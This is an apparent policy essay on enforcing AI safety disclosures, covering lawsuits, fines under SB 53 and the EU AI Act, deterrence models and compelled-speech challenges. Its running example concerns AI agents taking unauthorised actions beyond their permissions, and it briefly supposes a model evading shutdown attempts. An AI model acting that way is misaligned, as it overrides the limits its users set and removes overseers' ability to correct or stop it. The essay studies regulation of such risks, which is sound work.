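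Four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four advocacy groups filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Like Bonta, they want an injunction over AI agents that acted without human control. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it had to spend resources countering the practice.

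### Why the lawsuit does not rest on SB 53

The complaint does not appear to plead a separate claim under SB 53. Its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and news reports describe the same two claims. The $2,500 penalties come from the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under that law if it violates almost any other law. He could also ask to amend the complaint later.

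Several differences between the laws could explain his choice. The older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading assurances on subjects that SB 53 does not, and it has no good-faith exception. Bonta may also have preferred to rely on laws that judges have interpreted for decades, since no court has yet applied SB 53.

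He may have thought the other claims easier to prove, so the choice doesn't mean that OpenAI complied with SB 53. But if he wins on the older laws alone, courts will still not have decided what makes a safety disclosure materially false or when a developer's mistake is reasonable.

Older laws can also fill gaps in other AI statutes. LawAI expects California to enforce AB 2013, its law on disclosing training data, through the Unfair Competition Law, because AB 2013 has no enforcement provision. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law and common law, and its attorney general also wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. A state without a frontier AI law can therefore still challenge a false safety claim, though it may never have required the developer to publish any safety information.

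### A direction for the second error

In the running example, the developer reused its faulty scoring program despite the January warning. Before the Commission decides on a fine and publishes its censure, it could issue this direction on 21 August:

> Your technical documentation says that your second model took unauthorised actions in at most 1% of test runs. Our experts read a random sample of 1,000 runs and found unauthorised actions in 30, where your scoring program had counted 10. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, you must repair the program by 20 September and rescore every recorded run, including any you left out. By the same date, you must correct the documentation, giving the old rate, the new rate, the number of runs and the reason for the change, and send the correction to every company that builds products on the model. You must not use the old program in the documentation of any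 other model. We will treat the repair as complete if an evaluator approved by us reads 1,000 randomly chosen runs, without seeing the program's results, and disagrees with the program on five or fewer. You must give her the computing records so that she can confirm no runs are missing. If the program fails, you must tell your customers that the rate is about 3% and still under review, and repeat the check with a new sample by 20 October. If you miss a deadline without our agreement, we can fine you for that failure as well as for the original error. You can challenge this direction in the Court of Justice of the European Union.

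The old program misjudged about 2% of runs, so the evaluator would disagree with it about 20 times in 1,000 on average. The old program would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing. A repaired program that misjudged 0.2% of runs would pass about 98% of the time. The developer therefore can't expect to pass by changing the published number without repairing the program, but it has little reason to fear failing after a proper repair.

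The direction leaves out the public system card because Article 93 may not cover it. The Commission should ask the developer to correct the card on the same day, and a sensible developer would agree. If it refused, the Commission could publish the true rate in its own decision, and California's Attorney General could ask a court to order a correction.

The direction also doesn't restrict the model, because customers who know that the rate is 3% can reduce its permissions. If the AI Office's own tests showed that the model was also evading attempts to shut it down, the Commission should require the developer to disable the model's access to servers until the safeguards worked.

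## Fines and repeated violations

If the developer in the running example ignores the direction, or publishes a third card with the same false figure, the regulator can try to fine it. By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine for a false safety disclosure under the American frontier laws or the EU AI Act, so nobody yet knows how close fines will come to the legal maximum.

### The maximum fines

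| Law | Maximum fine | Higher for repetition? | Who sets the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Yes | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
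| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not expressly | European Commission |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | No fixed increase, but a judge can consider how persistent the misconduct was | A court |

In July 2025, California's *SB 53* provided for a civil penalty without naming an amount, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A later version set the maximum at $10 million. By September, legislators had cut it to $1 million, and the committee listed the cut among the changes meant to answer the bill's opponents.

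New York cut its maximum fines by the same proportion, according to Morrison Foerster. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million and any later one $30 million, but the amended limits are $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That would have removed the higher fine for repeated violations.

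The surviving wording of the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets the higher limit "per subsequent violation" but doesn't define "subsequent". If the Attorney General sued once over three false cards, she could argue that the second and third came after the first, so the limit is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $7 million in total. The developer would reply that a violation is subsequent only if a court had already found an earlier one, so the limit is $1 million per card, or $3 million in total. The developer's reading fits the idea that a repeat offender is someone who ignored a court's finding, but it would let a developer publish any number of false cards under the lower limit while the first case went through the courts.

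New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct its filing about its identity, owners and contacts, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amendments. Illinois allows the same daily amount, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The fine for misreporting safety information, such as a failure rate, probably doesn't grow by the day.

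In the EU, the 3% limit is higher than the fixed €15 million limit for any provider with turnover above €500 million. The European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* doesn't mention earlier violations, but it requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, and a developer that ignored a warning has committed a graver one. The Commission already treats repetition this way in competition cases, where its guidelines let it increase the basic amount of a fine by up to 100% for each earlier infringement of the same kind. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made under the code of practice, according to the European Commission's page on the article.

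### What counts as one violation

A limit on fines "per violation" means little until someone decides what counts as one violation. Suppose the developer in the running example repeats the 1% figure in four places in each of its three cards, leaves each card online for 200 days, and has 20,000 Californian customers who receive all three.

| Unit | Violations | Maximum under the Unfair Competition Law | Maximum under SB 53 |
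|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 3 | $7,500 | $3 million |
| False claim | 12 | $30,000 | $12 million |
| Day online | 600 | $1.5 million | $600 million |
| Customer misled, per card | 60,000 | $150 million | $60 billion |

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law would be trivial if courts counted one violation per document, but counting one per customer would make SB 53's penalties absurdly large. A judge would have to reduce a $60 billion penalty because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. The size of SB 53's penalty limit is therefore another reason to think legislators meant one violation per document.

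Under the Unfair Competition Law, judges decide case by case what counts as one violation. In a 1973 case against a company that sold encyclopaedias door to door, California's Supreme Court decided that the state should count the people who heard the false sales pitch, not the false statements in it. By that reasoning, a card that repeats the 1% figure four times would involve no more violations than one that gives it once.

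The pelvic-mesh case against Johnson & Johnson shows how large the total penalty can become. In 2016, California sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon over their marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant for women with incontinence or weakened pelvic support. A San Diego judge found in 2020 that they had marketed the implants deceptively by hiding or playing down serious risks, such as chronic pain. He based the number of violations on how many deceptive communications had gone out, and found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law. He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, or about $344 million in total. If he had counted, say, 100 different documents instead of the copies in circulation, the penalty at the same rate would have been $125,000.

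An appeals court accepted most of this method in 2022 but took off about $42 million, leaving $302 million. It removed the penalties for conversations between sales staff and doctors because the state had no evidence of what the staff said in each one. This part of the ruling should help a prosecutor in a system-card case, because every customer who opens the card sees the same words. The prosecutor would still need records of how many people in California received the card, and would have to persuade the judge that publishing a technical document on a website is enough like sending out a brochure.

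The maximum fine in California's lawsuit against OpenAI will also depend on how a judge counts violations. If the judge counted only 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum for the two defendants together would be $400,000. Counting every Californian customer who received a misleading assurance could make it hundreds of times higher.

### How long regulators have

The EU has finalized its time limits for fining model providers. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

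Suppose a developer sends the AI Office a false Model Report in March 2027, another in March 2028 and a third in March 2029, and the Commission takes no step that restarts the limitation period. If the reports are separate violations, the Commission can fine the developer for the first only until March 2032. If they are repeated conduct, the period starts only with the third report, and the Commission can fine the developer for all three until March 2034. A developer that calls its errors a single mistake in the hope of a single fine therefore weakens its argument that it is too late to fine it for the first report.

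The rules still in draft concern AI systems rather than models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposal from October 2026 with the same five-year period, six investigative steps that would each restart it, and a ten-year maximum. The proposal covers systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and AI in very large online platforms. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. For these systems, the Commission can also impose a penalty for each day a violation continues, which Article 101 doesn't allow it to do for models. A developer that sells the agent in the running example as its own product could face both sets of rules.

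California's Attorney General has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but SB 53's penalty section, as Public.Law reproduces it, contains no deadline. If a court applied the state's general one-year deadline for suits over statutory penalties, a false disclosure that nobody noticed for 18 months might escape SB 53's penalties. That would be a serious weakness, because such errors are hard to detect.

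### When a fine is large enough to deter

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender who cares only about money compares what he gains with what he expects to pay. For a safety disclosure, the condition is:

chance of detection × fine > gain from inaccuracy

If a developer saves $600,000 by publishing an unchecked figure and the fine is $1 million, the regulator has to catch more than 60% of errors to deter this. If the developer gains $5 million, for instance because the true figure would have delayed a release, a $1 million fine can't deter it even if the regulator catches every error.

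The European limit is much higher. If a developer has annual turnover of €40 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' turnover. SB 53's $1 million limit is about €876,000 at the September 2026 exchange rate, or about 12 minutes' turnover. The European maximum is roughly 1,370 times as high.

If developers expected the maximum fine of €1.2 billion, the Commission could deter an error that gains them $5 million by catching one such error in 270. But a high maximum deters developers only as far as they believe the regulator will use it, and the Commission, which has to keep fines proportionate, is unlikely to impose the maximum for one wrong number. If a developer expected a more plausible fine of €10 million, the Commission would have to catch about 44% of errors.

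The formula also assumes that the developer knows its figure is wrong. Many errors will come from carelessness, which is harder to deter. Suppose that a thorough check costs $600,000 per card and removes every error, and that one unchecked card in five is wrong. A developer that skips the check risks a $1 million fine on only a fifth of its cards. Even if the regulator catches every error, the developer expects to pay $200,000 per card in fines, which is less than the cost of checking. If the chance of detection is 30%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, the limit that California's legislators removed, before skipping the check became more expensive than doing it.

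Developers have other reasons to be accurate, including their reputations and some employees' concern for safety. A fine below Becker's threshold can still persuade a company to check its disclosures if it was already inclined to. But a regulator that relies on fines alone should work out whether they are large enough to deter violations.

### Harrington's model of targeting past offenders

Regulators with small fines and few inspectors can increase compliance by watching past offenders more closely. The economist Winston Harrington worked out how in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), while trying to explain why most American companies seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small.

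In one model, the regulator divides companies into two groups. It rarely inspects those in good standing and often inspects those it has recently caught breaking the rules. If an inspector catches a violation by a company in the lenient group, the company moves to the strict group, and it can return by complying. The threat of stricter treatment adds to the deterrent effect of the fine.

In a simple version for system cards, making a card accurate costs the developer $0.6 million, and the fine for an inaccurate one is $1 million. The regulator normally audits 30% of cards, chosen at random. When it catches a developer with an inaccurate card, each of that developer's next three cards has a 65% chance of being audited, after which the rate returns to 30%.

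At the normal rate, the developer expects a fine of $0.3 million for an inaccurate card. If caught, it also can't profit from inaccuracy on three cards, which brings the expected cost of an inaccurate card to about $0.44 million. That is still less than the cost of accuracy, so the developer publishes inaccurate cards. Under the stricter rate, the expected fine is $0.65 million, and accuracy is cheaper.

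The developer therefore repeats a cycle in which it publishes an average of 3.33 inaccurate cards, including the one that gets it caught, and then three accurate ones. Accurate cards make up 3 out of 6.33, or about 47%.

The regulator audits 46.6% of cards over the whole cycle. If it spread the same number of audits evenly, the expected fine would always be $0.466 million. That is below $0.6 million, so the developer would never publish an accurate card.

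The result depends on several assumptions. The developer cares only about money, knows the audit rates, and values next year's costs as much as today's. It freely chooses whether each card is accurate, and it publishes cards indefinitely. Audits find every error and never flag an accurate card, the regulator always collects the full $1 million, and a second offence during the strict period doesn't prolong it.

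If accuracy costs $0.4 million instead of $0.6 million, auditing evenly works better than targeting. It produces 100% accurate cards because the expected fine of $0.466 million exceeds the cost of accuracy, while targeting still produces 47%. At $0.7 million, neither scheme works. Targeting is better only when accuracy costs between about $0.47 million and $0.65 million, so a regulator that doesn't know the cost could choose the worse scheme.

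Audits that miss errors are a bigger problem. The 300-run test described earlier misses a threefold error about 20% of the time, so an audit rate of 65% catches only 52% of such errors. The expected fine therefore falls to $0.52 million, and the developer stops publishing accurate cards even under close watch.

The regulator can fix this by restarting the three-card period whenever it catches the developer again. A developer that publishes an inaccurate card then risks a longer period of strict audits as well as a fine, and this extra pressure is what Harrington meant by leverage. With perfect audits, a strict rate of about 52% would be enough, even though the expected fine alone would be less than the cost of accuracy.

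The higher fine for later violations could make disclosures even more accurate in New York and Illinois. If the regulator audited 30% of cards throughout, a developer with one violation on its record would expect to pay $0.9 million for its next inaccurate card, and would publish accurate ones from then on.

| Scheme | Average audit rate | Accurate cards |
|---|---|---|
| 65% audits for three cards after an error | 47% | 47% |
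| Same number of audits, spread evenly | 47% | None |
| 52% audits for three cards, restarted by each new error | 40% | 47% |
| 30% audits throughout, with a $3 million fine for later errors | 30% | All after the first caught error |

The last scheme needs the fewest audits, but it works only if the court imposes the full $3 million and the first violation stays on the record. It also does nothing about the inaccurate cards, again 3.33 on average, that the developer publishes before anyone catches it.

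Real companies don't change their behavior as sharply as Harrington's model predicts. Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested the model in a 2006 laboratory experiment. Participants broke the rules more often as compliance became more expensive, as the model predicts, but they didn't jump from full compliance to none. An AI regulator should expect targeting to change the share of cards that are accurate, rather than make all of them accurate or none.

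None of the laws requires random audits of system cards, but the AI Office and the state attorneys general can choose whose figures to check. The model gives them a reason to start with developers that have reported wrong figures before.

### The European fine against X

The closest European precedent for fining a company over poor disclosure comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaching three transparency duties, in the first non-compliance decision under that law (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

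One ground for the fine was the blue checkmark, which X sells to its users. The Commission found that it deceives people and exposes them to scams such as impersonation. People could think the mark meant X had verified who was behind an account, so it works much like a false statement about safety. The other two grounds were closer to missing or unusable documents. X's public database of advertisements was neither transparent nor reliably accessible, and X obstructed researchers who wanted data they were entitled to. X got 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

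AI developers can learn from X's €120 million fine that the Commission will fine a company for withholding information from outsiders, and that a poorly maintained disclosure can count as a breach even if nobody proves that a particular entry is false. They can learn less from the amount. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but X is private and doesn't publish its revenue (Dagens, *Musk and X challenge record €120 million EU fine*), so outsiders can't tell what percentage of its turnover the fine was.

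Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the EU's fine on X lower than expected and reported that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Elon Musk's wider businesses. The question of which revenues to count will also arise under the AI Act when a developer belongs to a larger group. For Google, 3% of the group's turnover would be far more than 3% of what it earns from AI models.

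X said in February 2026 that it had appealed to the EU's General Court. It accused the Commission of serious procedural errors, a strained reading of the law and violations of its right to defend itself (TAG24, *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*). The case was still pending in September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission says it has a solid case. Until the court rules, the decision is better evidence of what the Commission is willing to do than of what it is allowed to do.

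If a developer appealed a fine under the AI Act, the EU's judges could increase, reduce or cancel it.

### The fine for the third error

Suppose the developer in the running example, which has a turnover of €40 billion, repeats the error in its third card and Model Report. It had received a private warning about the first error and, after the second, a direction not to use the old scoring program for any other model. It used the program anyway because repairing it properly would have delayed the release and cost €10 million in sales.

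Under SB 53, the third card could cost the developer up to $1 million, the same as the first. If all three cards came out after January 2027, New York and Illinois could each seek up to $3 million for the third. Even if all three states won the maximum, the developer would pay $7 million for that card and still profit. California could seek more under the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted a separate violation for each of the 20,000 Californian customers who received the card, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

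The Commission could fine the developer up to €1.2 billion, but it should start from what the developer gained. If the developer thought it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed €40 million to make the decision a bad one. The Commission should add to that because the developer disobeyed a direction, so €60 million would be reasonable. That is 0.15% of turnover, a twentieth of the maximum and half of what X had to pay. If the Commission found that executives had known the rate was 3%, it would have good grounds for a fine several times larger.

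The fine should be lower if the developer finds the third error itself and reports it before anyone else notices. Detection is certain when a company reports its own error, so a fine slightly above the €10 million gain is enough to remove the profit. If the Commission charged €60 million anyway, the next developer to find a bug in its scoring program would have a strong reason not to report it.

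## How developers respond: narrower documents, amended frameworks and lawsuits

A fine for a false failure rate encourages a developer to check the figure, but also to leave it out. The developer in the running example could write in its fourth card that its model "rarely" takes unauthorised actions. A regulator that had counted 30 such actions in 1,000 runs would struggle to prove that 3% isn't rare. Developers can also weaken the promises in their frameworks, or ask a court to strike down the duty to publish.

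### Why penalties can make documents vaguer

Compare two promises that a developer might put in its safety framework:

> Before each release, we will score 1,000 runs of our workplace test. If the model takes unauthorised actions in more than 20 of them, we will not release it until a person approves every change it makes to a server.

> We will assess the model's tendency to exceed its permissions and consider additional monitoring as appropriate.

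Suppose the model takes 30 unauthorised actions in the 1,000 runs and the developer releases it without extra monitoring. If the developer made the precise promise, it has broken SB 53's duty to follow its framework, and good faith is no defence. The hedged promise would be kept as long as someone at the company had considered the matter, even briefly.

A careful company might expect to break the precise promise by accident in one release out of 20. If the regulator catches half of these lapses and the fine is $1 million, the promise costs the company an average of $25,000 per release, while the hedged promise costs almost nothing. A large developer can easily afford $25,000, but a $10 million fine would raise the average to $250,000. Fines large enough to make developers check their figures would therefore also make vague wording more attractive.

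Vagueness can also hurt the developer. A customer deciding whether to let a model administer its servers learns nothing from "rarely", and may prefer a rival that gives a number. "Rarely" may also violate the ban on misleading statements if the developer's own records show a rate of 3% and its engineers consider that alarming.

It is hard to tell how much of the existing vagueness comes from fear of penalties. The company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before SB 53's duties began. Chae and colleagues found vague safety warnings on Hugging Face, where most developers face little legal risk. They also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how often its card used safety and governance terms, and that the developer's identity mattered more. Habits inside companies may therefore explain more of the vagueness than the law or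 customers' demands do.

In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of that social media law, predicts that penalties will lead companies' compliance teams to water down the disclosures it still requires. A researcher could test whether AI developers respond the same way by counting the claims that include both a number and a method in each developer's cards before and after January 2026.

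### Framework changes in 2025 and 2026

Developers were revising their frameworks before any of the American frontier laws existed. In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework by adding a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added to its commitments by widening its framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

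Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version drops that pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic also introduced regular Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, which give outsiders more statements to check.

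There is no public evidence that Anthropic made this change because of SB 53, although the timing fits and a broken promise to pause could now lead to a fine. Semafor attributed the change to competition in its headline, and OpenAI had added its own clause about rivals the year before. The new condition is harder to enforce. To show that Anthropic should have paused, California's Attorney General might have to prove how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was and persuade a judge that the lead was significant.

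SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework without approval or advance notice, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise its limit for unauthorised actions from 2% to 5% on Monday, release a model with a 3% rate on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the published 2% limit still applied on Tuesday, but the law does not clearly settle the point.

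A developer's justification for amending its framework is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on false statements applies. A developer that cites "new evidence" when it only wanted to meet a launch date takes a legal risk. It can reduce that risk by writing that the change "reflects our current understanding", which is almost impossible to disprove. An amendment also shouldn't excuse an earlier breach. If the developer released the model before it changed the limit, it broke the promise that applied at the time.

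Legislators could close most of this gap by making any weaker commitment take effect 30 days after publication, and only for models that the developer has not yet begun to test. Developers could still revise their commitments, but they couldn't change the threshold for a model after seeing its test results.

### The developer that looks harder

Suppose two developers each publish 100 safety figures a year, ten of them wrong. The first rechecks half of its figures and finds five errors. The second rechecks ten and finds one. If both correct and report the errors they find and pay $1 million for each, the first pays five times as much, even though its documents now contain five errors and the second's contain nine. The first developer may therefore decide to check fewer figures the next year.

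A regulator should be careful about ranking developers by the number of errors they admit. It would do better to ask how many figures each developer checked and who found the errors. Five errors are a good sign if the company found and corrected them in its own review, but a bad sign if customers discovered them.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers a lower fine to a developer that reports its own mistake. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies this kind of reduction for decades. Under its audit policy, last revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through a systematic review, tells the agency within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60 days can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions, that part is reduced by 75%. The EPA can still collect any money the company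 saved by breaking the rule.

The evidence on this policy is fairly encouraging, with some important limits. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were mostly minor compared with those the EPA found itself. Companies may report late paperwork but not a leaking tank. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after inspections or other enforcement. Leniency therefore seems to work best where companies expect the regulator to find violations anyway, and no AI regulator has yet created that expectation.

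Brundage and colleagues propose a related protection, a safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practice to qualify, and the authors want to avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm. The safe harbour would protect a researcher who attacks a model's filters to test them, but not the developer whose filters fail, so a regulator that wants developers to admit when their figures are false needs a separate leniency rule.

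A dishonest developer could exploit such a rule by publishing a 1% rate that it knows to be false, winning $5 million in sales during the launch, and "discovering" the error three weeks later. If the regulator forgave everything, the developer would keep the money. The EPA can recover the gain, which removes the profit from this trick. The agency also refuses leniency if the company had the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within the past three years, or if the violation breaks an order.

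In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies with bad compliance records were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. This is a reason to be less lenient with past offenders, but refusing them all leniency would give a developer that has used its one chance a strong reason to hide its next error. An AI regulator should offer a smaller penalty reduction for a second confession and always recover what the developer gained from the error. It should give no reduction if a customer or an official found the error first.

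### Lawsuits over compelled speech

In the United States, a developer can also argue that the state has no right to make it publish anything, because the First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that how much a state must prove depends on which of three tests a judge applies.

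| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what somebody says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; states rarely succeed |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws survive |

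California lost an important case of this kind to X over AB 587, the social media law that Goldman criticised. The law required large platforms to tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and several other kinds of content, and how often they acted on it. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day.

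The state argued that AB 587 was a transparency measure that required companies to report only policies they already had. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024), writing for the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, answered that the important question was "transparency into what?" He accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech. But he thought that a report on what the company counts as hate speech reveals its opinion on a bitterly disputed subject, so he applied strict scrutiny. He suggested that the state could have informed consumers while requiring less of companies, for instance by having them say whether they moderated a category without defining it.

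California settled in February 2025, agreeing that the disputed reporting provisions were unconstitutional and paying X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News. The court entered final judgment on 4 March 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* reports. The rest of the law survived, including the duty to post terms of service. The judges did not hold that California must tolerate false statements, but without the duty to report on hate speech, the state could no longer use AB 587 to penalise a missing or false report on it.

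In a climate disclosure case on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a distinction that is more useful for AI. It let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied the middle test. But it held that the state probably can't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change. The judges thought the risk assessments required companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

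The ruling was 2–1 and isn't final. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, Judge Bennett would have blocked the emissions figures too, because he didn't think being useful to investors was enough to make information commercial speech.

Both sides could use the climate ruling in a challenge to SB 53. California would say that a failure rate is like a company's own emissions, since the developer measured it on its own product. A developer's framework is its own existing policy, and SB 53 lets the developer choose the thresholds. A challenger would say that an assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction about a disputed future, in a category the state invented. It could also cite an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring online businesses to report on risks to children. The court blocked it because businesses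 had to "opine on" those risks.

A court could accept each of these arguments for part of the law. In the running example, the state could still require the developer to disclose the 1% figure, but not its conclusion that the risk of losing control of the model is low. This would do limited damage to enforcement, because the figure is easier to prove false than the conclusion.

Penalties for false statements are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than the duty to publish. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state can punish a false claim in a sales document even if it couldn't have required the document. False statements outside commerce have more protection. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals but left fraud laws intact. A prosecutor should therefore pursue a false claim that customers relied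 on, such as the 1% rate, rather than a false opinion about the future of humanity.

If courts struck down the duty to publish but kept the ban on false statements, a developer could avoid every penalty by saying nothing, and customers would then know less than they do now.

### xAI and trade secrets

The leading test case for AI disclosures is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to AB 2013, California's law on training data. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including their sources, approximate size and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and saying its datasets were valuable because they were secret, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

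xAI makes two main arguments, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, summarises. One is that the law compels speech. The other relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. If a dataset is a trade secret, and a trade secret is property, then making the company publish it could count as a taking. The argument has some extra force for models released before the law passed, because their developers couldn't have known that they would have to describe the data.

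In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had spoken in general terms about the industry without showing what was special about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to claim that compliance would ruin it.

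Bernal was less sure about the speech argument. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test and said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that transparency served an important public interest (Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief in the case, which argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that transparency laws can break this hold.

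At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

A trade-secret claim would be weaker against SB 53, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets. The claim is also a much better defense for omitting a statement than for making a false one. A developer may have a good reason to hide how it built its workplace test, but it has no property right to tell customers that the failure rate is 1% when it is 3%.

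### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law when the two conflict. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would pre-empt conflicting state rules. The order's supporters argue that developers can't work under 50 different sets of rules. States answer that no federal law requires these safety documents, so pre-empting state laws would leave developers with no state or federal duty to produce them.

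An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes a new law from Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law. The FTC tried to build a case for such a ruling in a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026, which Mondaq describes. The agency argued that a company deceives customers if it secretly makes its model less accurate, for example to avoid unequal outcomes between groups, and that a state law that pushes companies to do so conflicts with the FTC Act. It singled out Colorado's AI law.

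This argument is weak against SB 53, which requires developers to describe their models, not to change the models' answers. A developer can obey both laws by publishing an accurate card. The FTC says a company can avoid a deception claim by clearly disclosing that it has altered the model's outputs.

Congress could go much further and cancel the publication duties that states impose. It could leave states free to enforce their general laws against deception, or bar that too. California's Attorney General based his case against OpenAI on such general laws, so a statute that cancelled only the publication duties might hardly affect it. The FTC could still pursue false claims to customers in either case.

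### Templates, methods and corrections

The legal cases and the problem of vagueness point towards the same remedy, which is to ask developers for specific facts on a standard form. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements, to tie them to the product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A form for the workplace test could look like this:

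| Subject | What a developer might write today | What a template could require |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Rarely took unauthorised actions" | 30 unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs |
| Definition | None | Any action outside the permissions set by the user, with worked examples of borderline cases |
| Excluded runs | None mentioned | 12 runs left out after a server failure |
| Scoring | "Automated" | A person reread 300 random runs and disagreed with the program on one |
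| Correction | The new figure silently replaces the old one | Rate changed from 1% to 3% on 20 September because of a faulty scoring program |

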